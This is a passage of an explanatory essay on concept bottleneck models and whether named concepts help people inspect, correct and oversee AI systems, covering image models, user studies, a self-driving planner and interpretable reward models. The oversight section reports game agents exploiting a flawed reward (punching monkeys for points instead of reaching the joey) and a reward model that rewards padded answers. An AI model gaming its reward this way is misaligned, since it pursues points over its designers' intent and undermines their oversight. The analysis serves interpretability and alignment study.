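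In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards. The Two and Four of Hearts appeared only in the straight flush, so they always occurred together, like the findings in the thought experiment. The units were 99.99% accurate, but most of their maps did not highlight the right card. The maps for the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades did, and each of those cards appeared in two hands, with different other cards in each. Some other cards also appeared in two such hands but did not get good maps, so varying the surrounding cards this much was not always enough to produce one.

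### Changing the rest of the picture

A more direct test is to alter the picture and see whether the unit's output changes. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels or other input features that fully determines the concept. A unit respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its output.

They began with simple pictures that had a square or a triangle at each of several positions. The shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. All the encoders reached perfect concept accuracy. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a shape's region that would most alter its unit's output. These changes moved the output, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Such a search can produce pictures unlike any the network would receive in use, so the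 researchers also tried covering parts of the picture. The table gives the average change in a unit's output.

| Pictures | Model | Own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
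| Birds | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

On the shape images, the seven-layer network mostly responded to the right region, although the search could still find changes elsewhere in the image that misled it. On the bird images, covering an unrelated part affected a concept's prediction almost as much as covering the part named in the concept. Most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and a unit that correctly outputs "no" for "red tail" need not change when the tail is covered. This could explain why the effects are small, but not why they are nearly equal. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered, presumably from the head and body.

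In the bird results, the outputs of models with concept embeddings or probabilistic bottlenecks changed less when an unrelated part disappeared, but they also changed less when the relevant part did. These results don't support Raman and colleagues' suggestion that such models may reduce the problem.

More varied training data helped in a milder test, which compared a unit's outputs on real images with the same value for its concept, where the outputs would ideally be equal. When the researchers trained on half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the largest differences fell to an average of 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds. Weight penalties and training on deliberately misleading pictures did not solve the harder problem of worst-case changes.

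### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

A unit that infers tail colour from the chest may work well as long as the chest predicts tail colour. In the TravelingBirds test, Koh and colleagues broke a different correlation, the one between birds and their backgrounds, by shuffling the backgrounds. The joint bottleneck's error rate was 14.5 points lower than the standard model's.

The concept units got about 7% of attributes wrong on the cut-and-pasted birds, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Some of the increase may come from the image editing itself, but the bottlenecks' advantage clearly didn't depend on the units ignoring the background.

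The advantage came from attributes that many species share. Sharing weakens an attribute's link to the background, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, 40 of which have black wings, including the black-billed cuckoo. The cuckoo always appears on forest paths, and no other species does. In training, "forest path" then has a correlation of 1 with "black-billed cuckoo" but only 0.14 with "black wings". To predict black wings from backgrounds, the encoder would have to learn 40 different kinds of place, whereas wing colour is a single cue that works for all 40 species.

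The model could still learn to predict attributes from the background, because each background identifies a species and therefore all its attributes. Species share attributes, which makes the model less likely to learn this shortcut but doesn't rule it out. An attribute found in only one species would be as closely tied to a background as the species itself.

Koh and colleagues warn that the protection depends on what changes between training and use, as well as on the choice of concepts. For instance, poor light that made brown wings look black would affect the concepts directly. TravelingBirds also keeps each bird's body intact, so a unit that predicts the tail from the chest would pass the test.

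### Labels from image-text models

When a program supplies the labels instead of a person, even the first sense of "represents" is in doubt. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same concept lists that people had used and compared the models' labels with the people's. The models were CLIP; Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around things that a phrase describes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about a picture. Each cell below gives precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) and then recall (the share of the true labels that the model finds), both averaged over classes.

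| Annotator | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The poor results on shapes are surprising because colours and simple shapes are familiar concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the pictures the annotators had trained on. They expect larger models to do better. The models they tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

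A model could score well on final answers and poorly on concepts. On the shapes, a label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 for final answers and 0.31 for concepts, while a bottleneck trained on the true labels scored 0.99 for both. On the birds, the label-free model scored 0.68 for species and 0.25 for concepts. A model trained with Grounding DINO's labels scored higher on concepts, at 0.79, but lower on species, at 0.60. The concept scores are supposed to be AUCs, but random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, so the scores of 0.31 and 0.25 are puzzling. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

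*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why final accuracy can be uninformative about whether concepts match their labels. Suppose an image network represents a picture by two numbers, a and b, and two randomly chosen concepts are 2a + b and a − b. If their scores are 7 and 2, a must be 3 and b must be 1. The final classifier can therefore recover both numbers from scores that have no meaning as concepts. Real networks use hundreds of numbers, but if these vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are generally enough to recover them.

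To see what the units had learned, the researchers used drawings that each showed one of 36 kinds of object, such as a red striped square. They compared a fixed rule, which gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right, with a final classifier trained on the units' scores.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
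|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy revealed none of the failures. In the second row, the units learned "striped" and similar concepts from abstract patterns, but this learning did not transfer to the objects. Developers can check for this risk without concept labels by training another classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The easier the sets were to tell apart, the more errors the units made on the new pictures, with a correlation above 0.9 across pairs of datasets.

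Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out. If errors flip a random 25% of labels, striped objects are labelled "striped" 75% of the time and other objects 25% of the time, so a unit that learns these averages still separates them. But if an annotator makes a systematic error, such as reporting a boat whenever there is water, a unit trained on its labels learns to detect water instead of boats.

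Grounding DINO's row shows another weakness of concept accuracy. The annotator often missed concepts that were present. If a concept is uncommon, a unit that nearly always outputs "no" is right about most pictures but gives the fixed rule almost no information. Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking annotators by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's inner values. Grounding DINO was the best of the three by that measure, at 0.142 against 0.152 and 0.155, but produced by far the worst result with the fixed rule, so correlation alone is a poor guide to which annotator to use.

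The design of the bottleneck can make the names irrelevant to accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many recent models compute concept scores as weighted sums of an image network's outputs h(x), and then compute the answer as weighted sums of the scores. Two such steps collapse into one:

$$W_f\,(W_c\, h(x)) = (W_f W_c)\,h(x) = W\,h(x)$$

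With enough concepts, W can be any matrix, regardless of the concepts' names. Models of this kind classified objects into 100 categories with more than 85% accuracy even when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

To remedy this, Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept scores. With that step, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to roughly 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring how evenly an image's match scores spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. A perfectly even spread has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61. On the same 100 kinds of object, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller for birds, at 4.31 for the real attributes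 and 4.49 for Roman law.

*Concepts Worth Having* tries to repair automatic labels with a few human ones. Debole and colleagues start from the premise that an image-text model may label a particular picture wrongly but still place similar pictures close together in its numerical space. Experts label a small share of the images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to nearby images. The assumed similarity between two images with positions z and z′ is proportional to

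$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where ρ is a distance learned from the data. An expert's label counts strongly for an image at distance ρ, where this factor is 0.61, and hardly at all at 3ρ, where it is 0.01. With labels on as little as 1% of the data, the method predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on automatic labels alone. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, so a user has a better idea of which concept predictions to doubt. If spurs and narrowing always occur together in the labelled 1%, though, the experts' labels can't separate them either.

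### Concept frustration

A list of concepts may also conflict with the structure that a network has learned. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls, but descending into the ocean reduces both. The traveller has no concept of depth, and without it the other two concepts seem to contradict each other.

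To look for such cases, the researchers compare directions in an image or language network's inner space. A bottleneck supplies a direction q for each named concept. A sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to rebuild the network's inner values from a few features at a time, supplies a direction d for each unnamed feature. They measure the similarity of two directions u and v by

$$S(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \bar F v}{\sqrt{u^\top \bar F u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \bar F v}}, \qquad \bar F = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,g g^\top$$

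Here p is the probability that a separate, ordinary classifier assigns to "yes", and g is the slope of that classifier's logit with respect to the inner values. Directions count as similar if moving along them affects the prediction in similar ways. The average covers examples on which the classifier is undecided. With only one example, every similarity would be 1 or −1, so no conflict could appear.

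Two named concepts and an unnamed feature are frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign} S(q_1,q_2) \neq \operatorname{sign}\big[S(q_1,d)\,S(q_2,d)\big]$$

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.3 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to a feature that tracks depth. The product of the last two is +0.30, which has the opposite sign from −0.3, so the three are frustrated. The pair's score is the size of the largest such product, here 0.30, and a list's score is the average over its pairs.

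In simulations, the score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably distinguish the two. The researchers also generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the missing concepts related to the named ones. Frustration lowered the bottlenecks' accuracy without making the task harder for an ordinary network. It also made predictions of the named concepts less accurate and distorted the correlations between them, so leaving out one concept can make the units for the named concepts less reliable.

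For a real language task, the researchers used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with the intensity of the sentiment. Adding intensity to the list of concepts lowered the frustration between the other two. Adding "solid wing pattern" to "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" had the same effect in a task of telling gulls from terns.

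The evidence from these tasks is weak. The p-value was 0.0488 in both, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew were in conflict, so the tests don't show that a high score would help anyone find a concept they had not thought of. Frustration also doesn't prove that a unit has the wrong meaning. The traveller's two distances are both correct, and only the expectation that they must move in opposite directions is wrong.

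## Correcting concepts by hand, and whether people benefit

A concept unit that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if somebody notices the mistake and corrects the model's estimate through an intervention.

Suppose a simplified model scores narrowing and spurs from 0 to 3 and computes the grade as

$$\hat y = 0.6 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{spur}$$

For one X-ray, the encoder outputs 2 for narrowing and 1.5 for spur, so the grade is 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2. The encoder doesn't run again, so the narrowing score stays at 2 even if the same flaw affected it.

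If 2 is the right score for narrowing, the edit removes the whole error. But if the encoder also got the narrowing wrong, scoring it 2 when it should be 3, the correct grade is 1.8. The model originally gave this grade only because its two errors cancelled out. Correcting the spur alone therefore makes the grade less accurate until the radiologist corrects the narrowing too.

### Simulated corrections

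To test whether corrections help on average, Koh and colleagues had a program replace predicted findings with the labels in the dataset. For the knee data, the program corrected findings in a fixed order that the researchers had chosen using separate validation data. Correcting the first two lowered the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, cutting the average squared error by nearly half.

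The independent bottleneck gained the most from corrections. It was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models without corrections, but better than both after the program had corrected all ten findings. Its label predictor had learned from true findings, which are what corrections supply. Corrections made one joint model, which had a low concept weight, slightly worse. So the best way to train a bottleneck depends partly on how often people will correct it.

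Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a plain weighted sum instead of a small three-layer network. The two versions had been about equally accurate before any corrections, and Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. This is a disadvantage for people who prefer weighted sums because they are easy to interpret.

On the bird photographs, the program corrected a whole group of attributes at a time, such as everything about wing colour, and only if the relevant part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups, probably because it chose groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. The joint model responded better to corrections when it passed on probabilities instead of logits, but this made it less accurate without corrections.

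Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these bird results are optimistic, because with species-level labels a correction can give the model information that the particular bird doesn't show. The knee labels don't have this problem. Koh and colleagues take the knee results as a hint that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say only careful studies with people could establish this.

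### Which concept to correct first

A doctor who has time to check only two findings out of ten needs a way to choose them. One common rule is to start with the concepts whose predictions are least certain. Marcinkevičs and colleagues tried this on animal photographs, and accuracy rose faster than when they corrected randomly chosen concepts.

Uncertainty is only half of what matters, because some concepts hardly affect the output. Suppose the label predictor is a weighted sum, and a yes-or-no concept has weight w and a predicted probability p. If the probability is well calibrated, replacing it with the true value changes the output by w(1 − p) with probability p, and by −wp otherwise. The average squared change is

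$$p\,w^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,w^2p^2 = w^2\,p(1-p)$$

A spur with p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 scores 0.01, while narrowing with p = 0.9 and a weight of 1 scores 0.09. The doctor should therefore check the narrowing first, even though the model's prediction for it is much more certain.

Both rules fail when the encoder is confidently wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a spur that isn't there, either rule puts that finding near the end of the list. A doctor who looks at the X-ray may spot the error at once, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone to choose what she checks.

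### Corrections in ordinary networks

Marcinkevičs and colleagues also tested corrections in networks without a bottleneck, using the search for new inner values described earlier. They measure how well corrections work by the average fall in the task loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[L_Y(\hat y, y) - L_Y(\hat y', y)\big]$$

Here ŷ is the original output and ŷ′ is the output after the correction. If corrections reduce the loss from 0.9 to 0.4 on average, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that giving the model true information makes its predictions worse.

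This score can also serve as a training goal. The researchers keep the early layers and the probe fixed, edit the inner values to match the true concepts, and train the later layers to give the right answer from the edited values. Only the probe and this training step need concept labels, so a smaller labelled set is enough.

The hardest test used two public collections of chest X-rays, with 14 yes-or-no labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The task was to predict one label, whether the X-ray showed any finding at all, and the other 13 served as the concepts. Correcting the concepts didn't help ordinary networks on either collection. After the extra training, corrections did help, and they improved the networks more than they improved a joint concept bottleneck.

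The retrained networks were also more accurate than the bottleneck before any corrections, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.81 compared with 0.79 and 0.77. For post-hoc bottlenecks, which add concept scores to an already trained network, corrections either made no difference or made performance worse.

The task exaggerates the benefit of corrections, though, because somebody who has supplied the true values of 13 findings has nearly answered the question of whether there are any findings. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary network can learn to use a doctor's input, but much weaker evidence that this would save the doctor any work.

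### Unfamiliar inputs

Corrections should be most valuable when the input is unlike the training data, since a radiologist, for example, can often read a noisy X-ray that confuses a network. But in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that designs that also let information bypass the concepts may not benefit from corrections on such inputs.

In a plain bottleneck, each correction replaces an unreliable value with a fixed one, such as 1 for "present". Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy picture as for a clean one, so it is equally accurate on both. In a model with concept embeddings, a correction selects a vector computed from the picture, so noise in the picture still alters what the label predictor receives. Even with every concept corrected, such a model was significantly less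 accurate on pictures with slight random noise than on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

They propose that after a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. In the reptile example, the true concept values alone allow 70% accuracy. If a model gets only 60% right on blurred versions of the photographs after both concepts are corrected, it would be more accurate if it ignored the picture and made the best guess from the concepts.

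Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector c̄ for "present" and another for "absent", and adds a residual r(x) computed from the picture. It shrinks the residual when the concept prediction is uncertain:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

H is the uncertainty of the prediction in bits. About 92% of the residual gets through at a probability of 0.99, and 53% at 0.9. At 0.5 none gets through, so a correction has the same fixed effect as in a plain bottleneck.

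Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM gained more from corrections than other designs, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. MixCEM depends on unfamiliar inputs making the concept predictions less certain, as noise did for the bird photographs. If the encoder's predictions stayed confident on a picture from a new X-ray machine, the model would still let most of the residual through. Some designs in the leakage debate also train models to respond well to corrections, but training only on familiar pictures doesn't guarantee that a model will work well on unfamiliar ones.

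### What the simulations assume

In all of these experiments, a program makes the corrections instead of a person. It looks up the right value, so it never misreads a picture, and it corrects every concept it is asked to. The experiments also score the model's output, whereas in a hospital what matters is the doctor's decision.

To see how much this could matter, let q be the share of concept values that the model gets wrong. Suppose a person fixes a share a of the wrong values and spoils a share b of the right ones. The share of wrong values after editing is

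$$q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b$$

so editing improves the concepts only if aq is greater than b(1 − q). The simulations set a = 1 and b = 0 for every concept they check, and under those conditions editing can't make the concepts worse. With a fairly accurate model the real balance is delicate, because there are many more right values to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If 10% of values are wrong and a person fixes half of them, she does net harm once she spoils more than about 5.6% of the rest.

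### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with human participants. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people identified sparrows in photographs as either Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows.

Each task used an independently trained bottleneck that predicted the label from a weighted sum of six yes-or-no concepts. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to disagree about whether one conveys time pressure. Few people know these sparrows, but anyone can see whether a chest has stripes.

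Bogani and colleagues assigned people to four groups. The first got no support, the second saw the model's answer, the third saw the answer and the six concepts, and the fourth could also switch any concept on or off and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items and rated their confidence, without learning whether they were right. The model was right about eight of the ten items.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
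|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. On sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while people who saw only the answer did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group, so the evidence that concepts help more than the answer alone is weak.

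The gains look even smaller when compared with the model's own accuracy. Anyone who always accepted its answer would have been right 80% of the time, and people given the most support did only three percentage points better.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when people make different mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its answer and concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Advocates of concept bottlenecks hope for this result, since a strange set of concepts should warn people that the answer may be wrong too. But the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the sparrow experiment found no significant differences on the model's mistakes. In that experiment, people who saw concepts were more accurate mainly when the model was right, at about 90% compared with 74% for people without support.

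People with editable concepts were more confident than people with no support, but only in the sparrow experiment, and no other groups differed in confidence. Overall trust in the model didn't differ between the groups. In both experiments, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the answer-only group that the system could beat a novice. A little less trust may be appropriate, since the model is wrong a fifth of the time.

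### Whether editing itself helped

People who could edit the concepts made an average of 6.9 changes to the 60 concept values for the emails and 9.6 for the sparrows. They were more likely to change a value that disagreed with the dataset's label.

| Task | Wrong values changed | Right values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% |

At these rates, the formula above gives a break-even point of about 13% wrong concepts on sparrows and about 29% on emails. Editing improves the concepts when the share that are wrong is above that point.

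If each change was to a different value, the rates and the average number of changes also show roughly how many values each person fixed or spoiled. People fixed about eight values and spoiled about two on sparrows, but fixed two or three and spoiled four or five on emails. So email editing probably moved the concepts further from their labels, although a person who disagrees with a label such as "time pressure" isn't necessarily wrong.

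This fits the results for individual items. People were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they edited something and 79% of the rest. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. But people chose when to edit, so the gap on sparrows may partly reflect which birds they made edits for and how carefully they were looking.

Of the people who could edit concepts, 36% never did on emails and 35% never did on sparrows. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, accuracy in the editing group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the answer-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). They present this as evidence that active use of the concepts matters.

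However, the comparison is no longer between random groups, because it drops the least active people from one group and keeps their counterparts in the other. The published averages imply that the people who never edited got about 77% of the sparrows right, while the group without the editing feature saw the same answers and concepts and got 82% right. This suggests that the people who never edited were less careful to begin with, and leaving out careless people would raise any group's average.

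Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because the same exclusion made little difference on emails. That is reasonable, though effort may matter less when people already know the task. The cleanest test of editing compares the two randomly assigned concept groups, whose accuracy was the same on emails and differed by one point on sparrows. Any benefit from seeing concepts was therefore present even when people couldn't change them.

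The sparrow experiment was also a favourable setting, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand. However, the experiment may understate how much support helps. The researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the group without support, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful.

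From the two experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people engage with them. This is plausible, but emails and sparrows differ in many ways, so the experiments can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of clear concepts. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a radiologist would make fewer mistakes about bone spurs but might have less to gain from a model's help.

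### Concept explanations in a self-driving car

People can also act on a concept without editing it. In *Nature* in September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional described CW-Net, which shows a driver concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car is moving. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner, the network that chooses the car's path. They trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes and had the new system imitate the original planner's decisions.

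*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The driver became more cautious. Later analysis supported that caution by showing that a backup braking system had been stopping the car, because the planner was choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist.

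The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains how this could happen. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. An ordinary display of detected objects would have shown the cyclist and reinforced the driver's mistaken belief. CW-Net helped because its concepts came from inside the planner.

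It is less clear that the concepts fully determine the driving. Tomov writes that the final stage "only takes action based on these human-interpretable concepts" and that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test contradicts the second claim, because the backup system did the braking. The first claim is only about the planner, and The Rundown says only that the concept layer's outputs feed into a stage of the planner that scores possible paths.

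A score for "close to cyclist" doesn't contain a steering angle, so that stage must also receive the paths themselves. Two scenes with identical concept scores could then lead to different driving. The scores are also probabilities, which can carry unlabelled information, and training the system to imitate the old planner rewards it for using any such information that helps. Tomov reports that driving performance was within 1% of leading planners, but this doesn't show whether the named concepts were sufficient or whether extra information made up for what they lacked.

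The concepts do appear to lie on the path to the planner's decision, which an auxiliary loss does not ensure. Removing the cone showed that the cone did not cause the planner to stop, but it did not show that the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" did. Setting that concept to zero in the cone case and checking whether the planner still chose to stop would test this directly.

The researchers also ran online studies of whether the explanations help people predict what a car will do. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 people who passed attention checks. The researchers reported that people predicted better with concepts, including for surprising events. But the larger study used recordings of a car driven by a person, so it is only indirect evidence about anticipating an automated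 car on a public road.

None of these studies measured crashes. A prediction also has to come early enough for a driver to act on it. Reading the display takes drivers' eyes off the road, and The Rundown notes that they needed time to interpret the probabilities on it.

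## Whether a bottleneck supports oversight of values

CW-Net's concepts describe traffic conditions, such as a nearby cyclist. A more ambitious use of named concepts would be to show people how much weight an AI system gives to honesty or to the risk of harm, and let them change it. Most of the work towards this concerns language models, which developers often train using scores that a reward model gives to their answers. A designer can put a bottleneck in the language model itself or in the reward model, and the choice affects what an overseer could do with it.

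### The agent and its reward

If the acting system has a bottleneck, an overseer can read the concept values behind a particular action, change one of them, or permanently remove a concept. If the bottleneck is in the reward model instead, the overseer can read what training rewards and adjust it before training starts. But the trained model is then an ordinary network, so the overseer can't read concept values for its answers.

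*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) puts bottlenecks into agents that learn Atari games from rewards. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn these into relations such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action.

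In Pong, the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's program follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, both this agent and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal this reliance. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game. An overseer who checked only the reward would have found nothing wrong, because the designers wanted the agent to win points.

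Inspecting the agent uncovered the problem in Pong, but in Kangaroo the reward itself was at fault and needed to be changed. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to do that instead. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, and their agent then completed the level.

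The researchers could read the objects for these agents almost perfectly from the game's memory, but no such record exists for "harm". Even with good concepts, an overseer has to find out which ones matter. *Prism* (2026) tested a bottleneck in an agent that plays Go using numbered concepts such as C16. Overriding the active concept changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. The agent's win rate fell from 100% to 51.8% when random moves replaced its choices wherever C16 was active, although C16 was active in only 15.4% of positions. Doing the same for the most frequent concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's play depends on it.

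### Nineteen scores and a gate

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. It gives each answer a single score R, and training fits the scores to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$$

A developer can't tell from one number whether an answer did well because of its content or its length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model called ArmoRM that gives 19 scores instead. They froze a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted weighted sums of its inner values to ratings from existing datasets, on objectives such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. A small network called the gate then reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1:

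$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r′ᵢ is the adjusted score for objective i. The weights depend on the prompt because safety matters a great deal when a request could easily lead to harm, but hardly at all for a maths problem.

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, and any difference between their rewards must come from the 19 scores. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues trained sequentially, is therefore a real bottleneck for ranking answers to the same prompt. It is less readable than this suggests, because the 19 objectives include an "overall score" and an "overall quality". If a reward rests mainly on those two, a reader learns little more from it than from an ordinary reward.

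On RewardBench, a set of tests in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM also learned from many extra ratings and comparisons, so the gain doesn't measure how much the named objectives contributed, but it does show that a developer could include them without losing accuracy.

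Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives rose with verbosity, which was itself one of the rated objectives. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose λᵢ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With Pearson correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of the original score and the verbosity score, divided by the variance of the verbosity score.

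An invented example shows what the correction does. Someone asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together, and gets a short, sound answer A and a padded, somewhat overconfident answer B. The "helpfulness" unit outputs the true helpfulness score plus half the amount by which verbosity exceeds 0.5.

| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
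| True helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "Helpfulness" as scored | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Verbosity | none | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Reward with true helpfulness | | 0.800 | 0.670 |
| Reward as scored | | 0.725 | 0.770 |
| Reward after correction, λ = 0.5 | | 0.675 | 0.545 |

A is better on all three values, but B gets the higher reward, and training on such rewards would teach the language model to pad its responses. Subtracting half of the verbosity score from the "helpfulness" score restores A's original lead of 0.13. For simplicity, the example corrects only the "helpfulness" score.

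But λ = 0.5 is right only if length is unrelated to real helpfulness in the reference data. If helpfulness there rises by 0.2 for each unit of verbosity, removing all correlation requires λ = 0.7. Two other answers might differ only in length and true helpfulness, with a thorough one at helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.9 and a brief one at 0.7 and 0.2. The unit outputs 1.00 and 0.55, which the correction lowers to 0.37 and 0.41. The brief answer then scores higher although the thorough one is more helpful, because the correction also removes the part of the association with length that reflects real helpfulness.

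Naming the objectives also didn't make ArmoRM's reward easy to read from outside. *reward-lens* (2026) found directions in the model's internal space for six properties, including agreement and hedging, and compared each with the direction in which the reward increases. The closest match had a cosine of 0.080, compared with 0.340 in Skywork, an ordinary reward model, where 1 would mean the same direction. An auditor of ArmoRM therefore has to rely on the model's own labels more than on outside tests of this kind. The low figure isn't a defect in itself, since a reward that mixes many objectives needn't line up with any one of them.

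### Buying the most useful labels

Rating every answer on every objective is expensive. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to use a labelling budget efficiently. Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model has ten concepts, such as honesty, coherence and safety, and like ArmoRM it weights them according to the prompt. It represents each concept score as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Each label records which of two answers is better on one concept.

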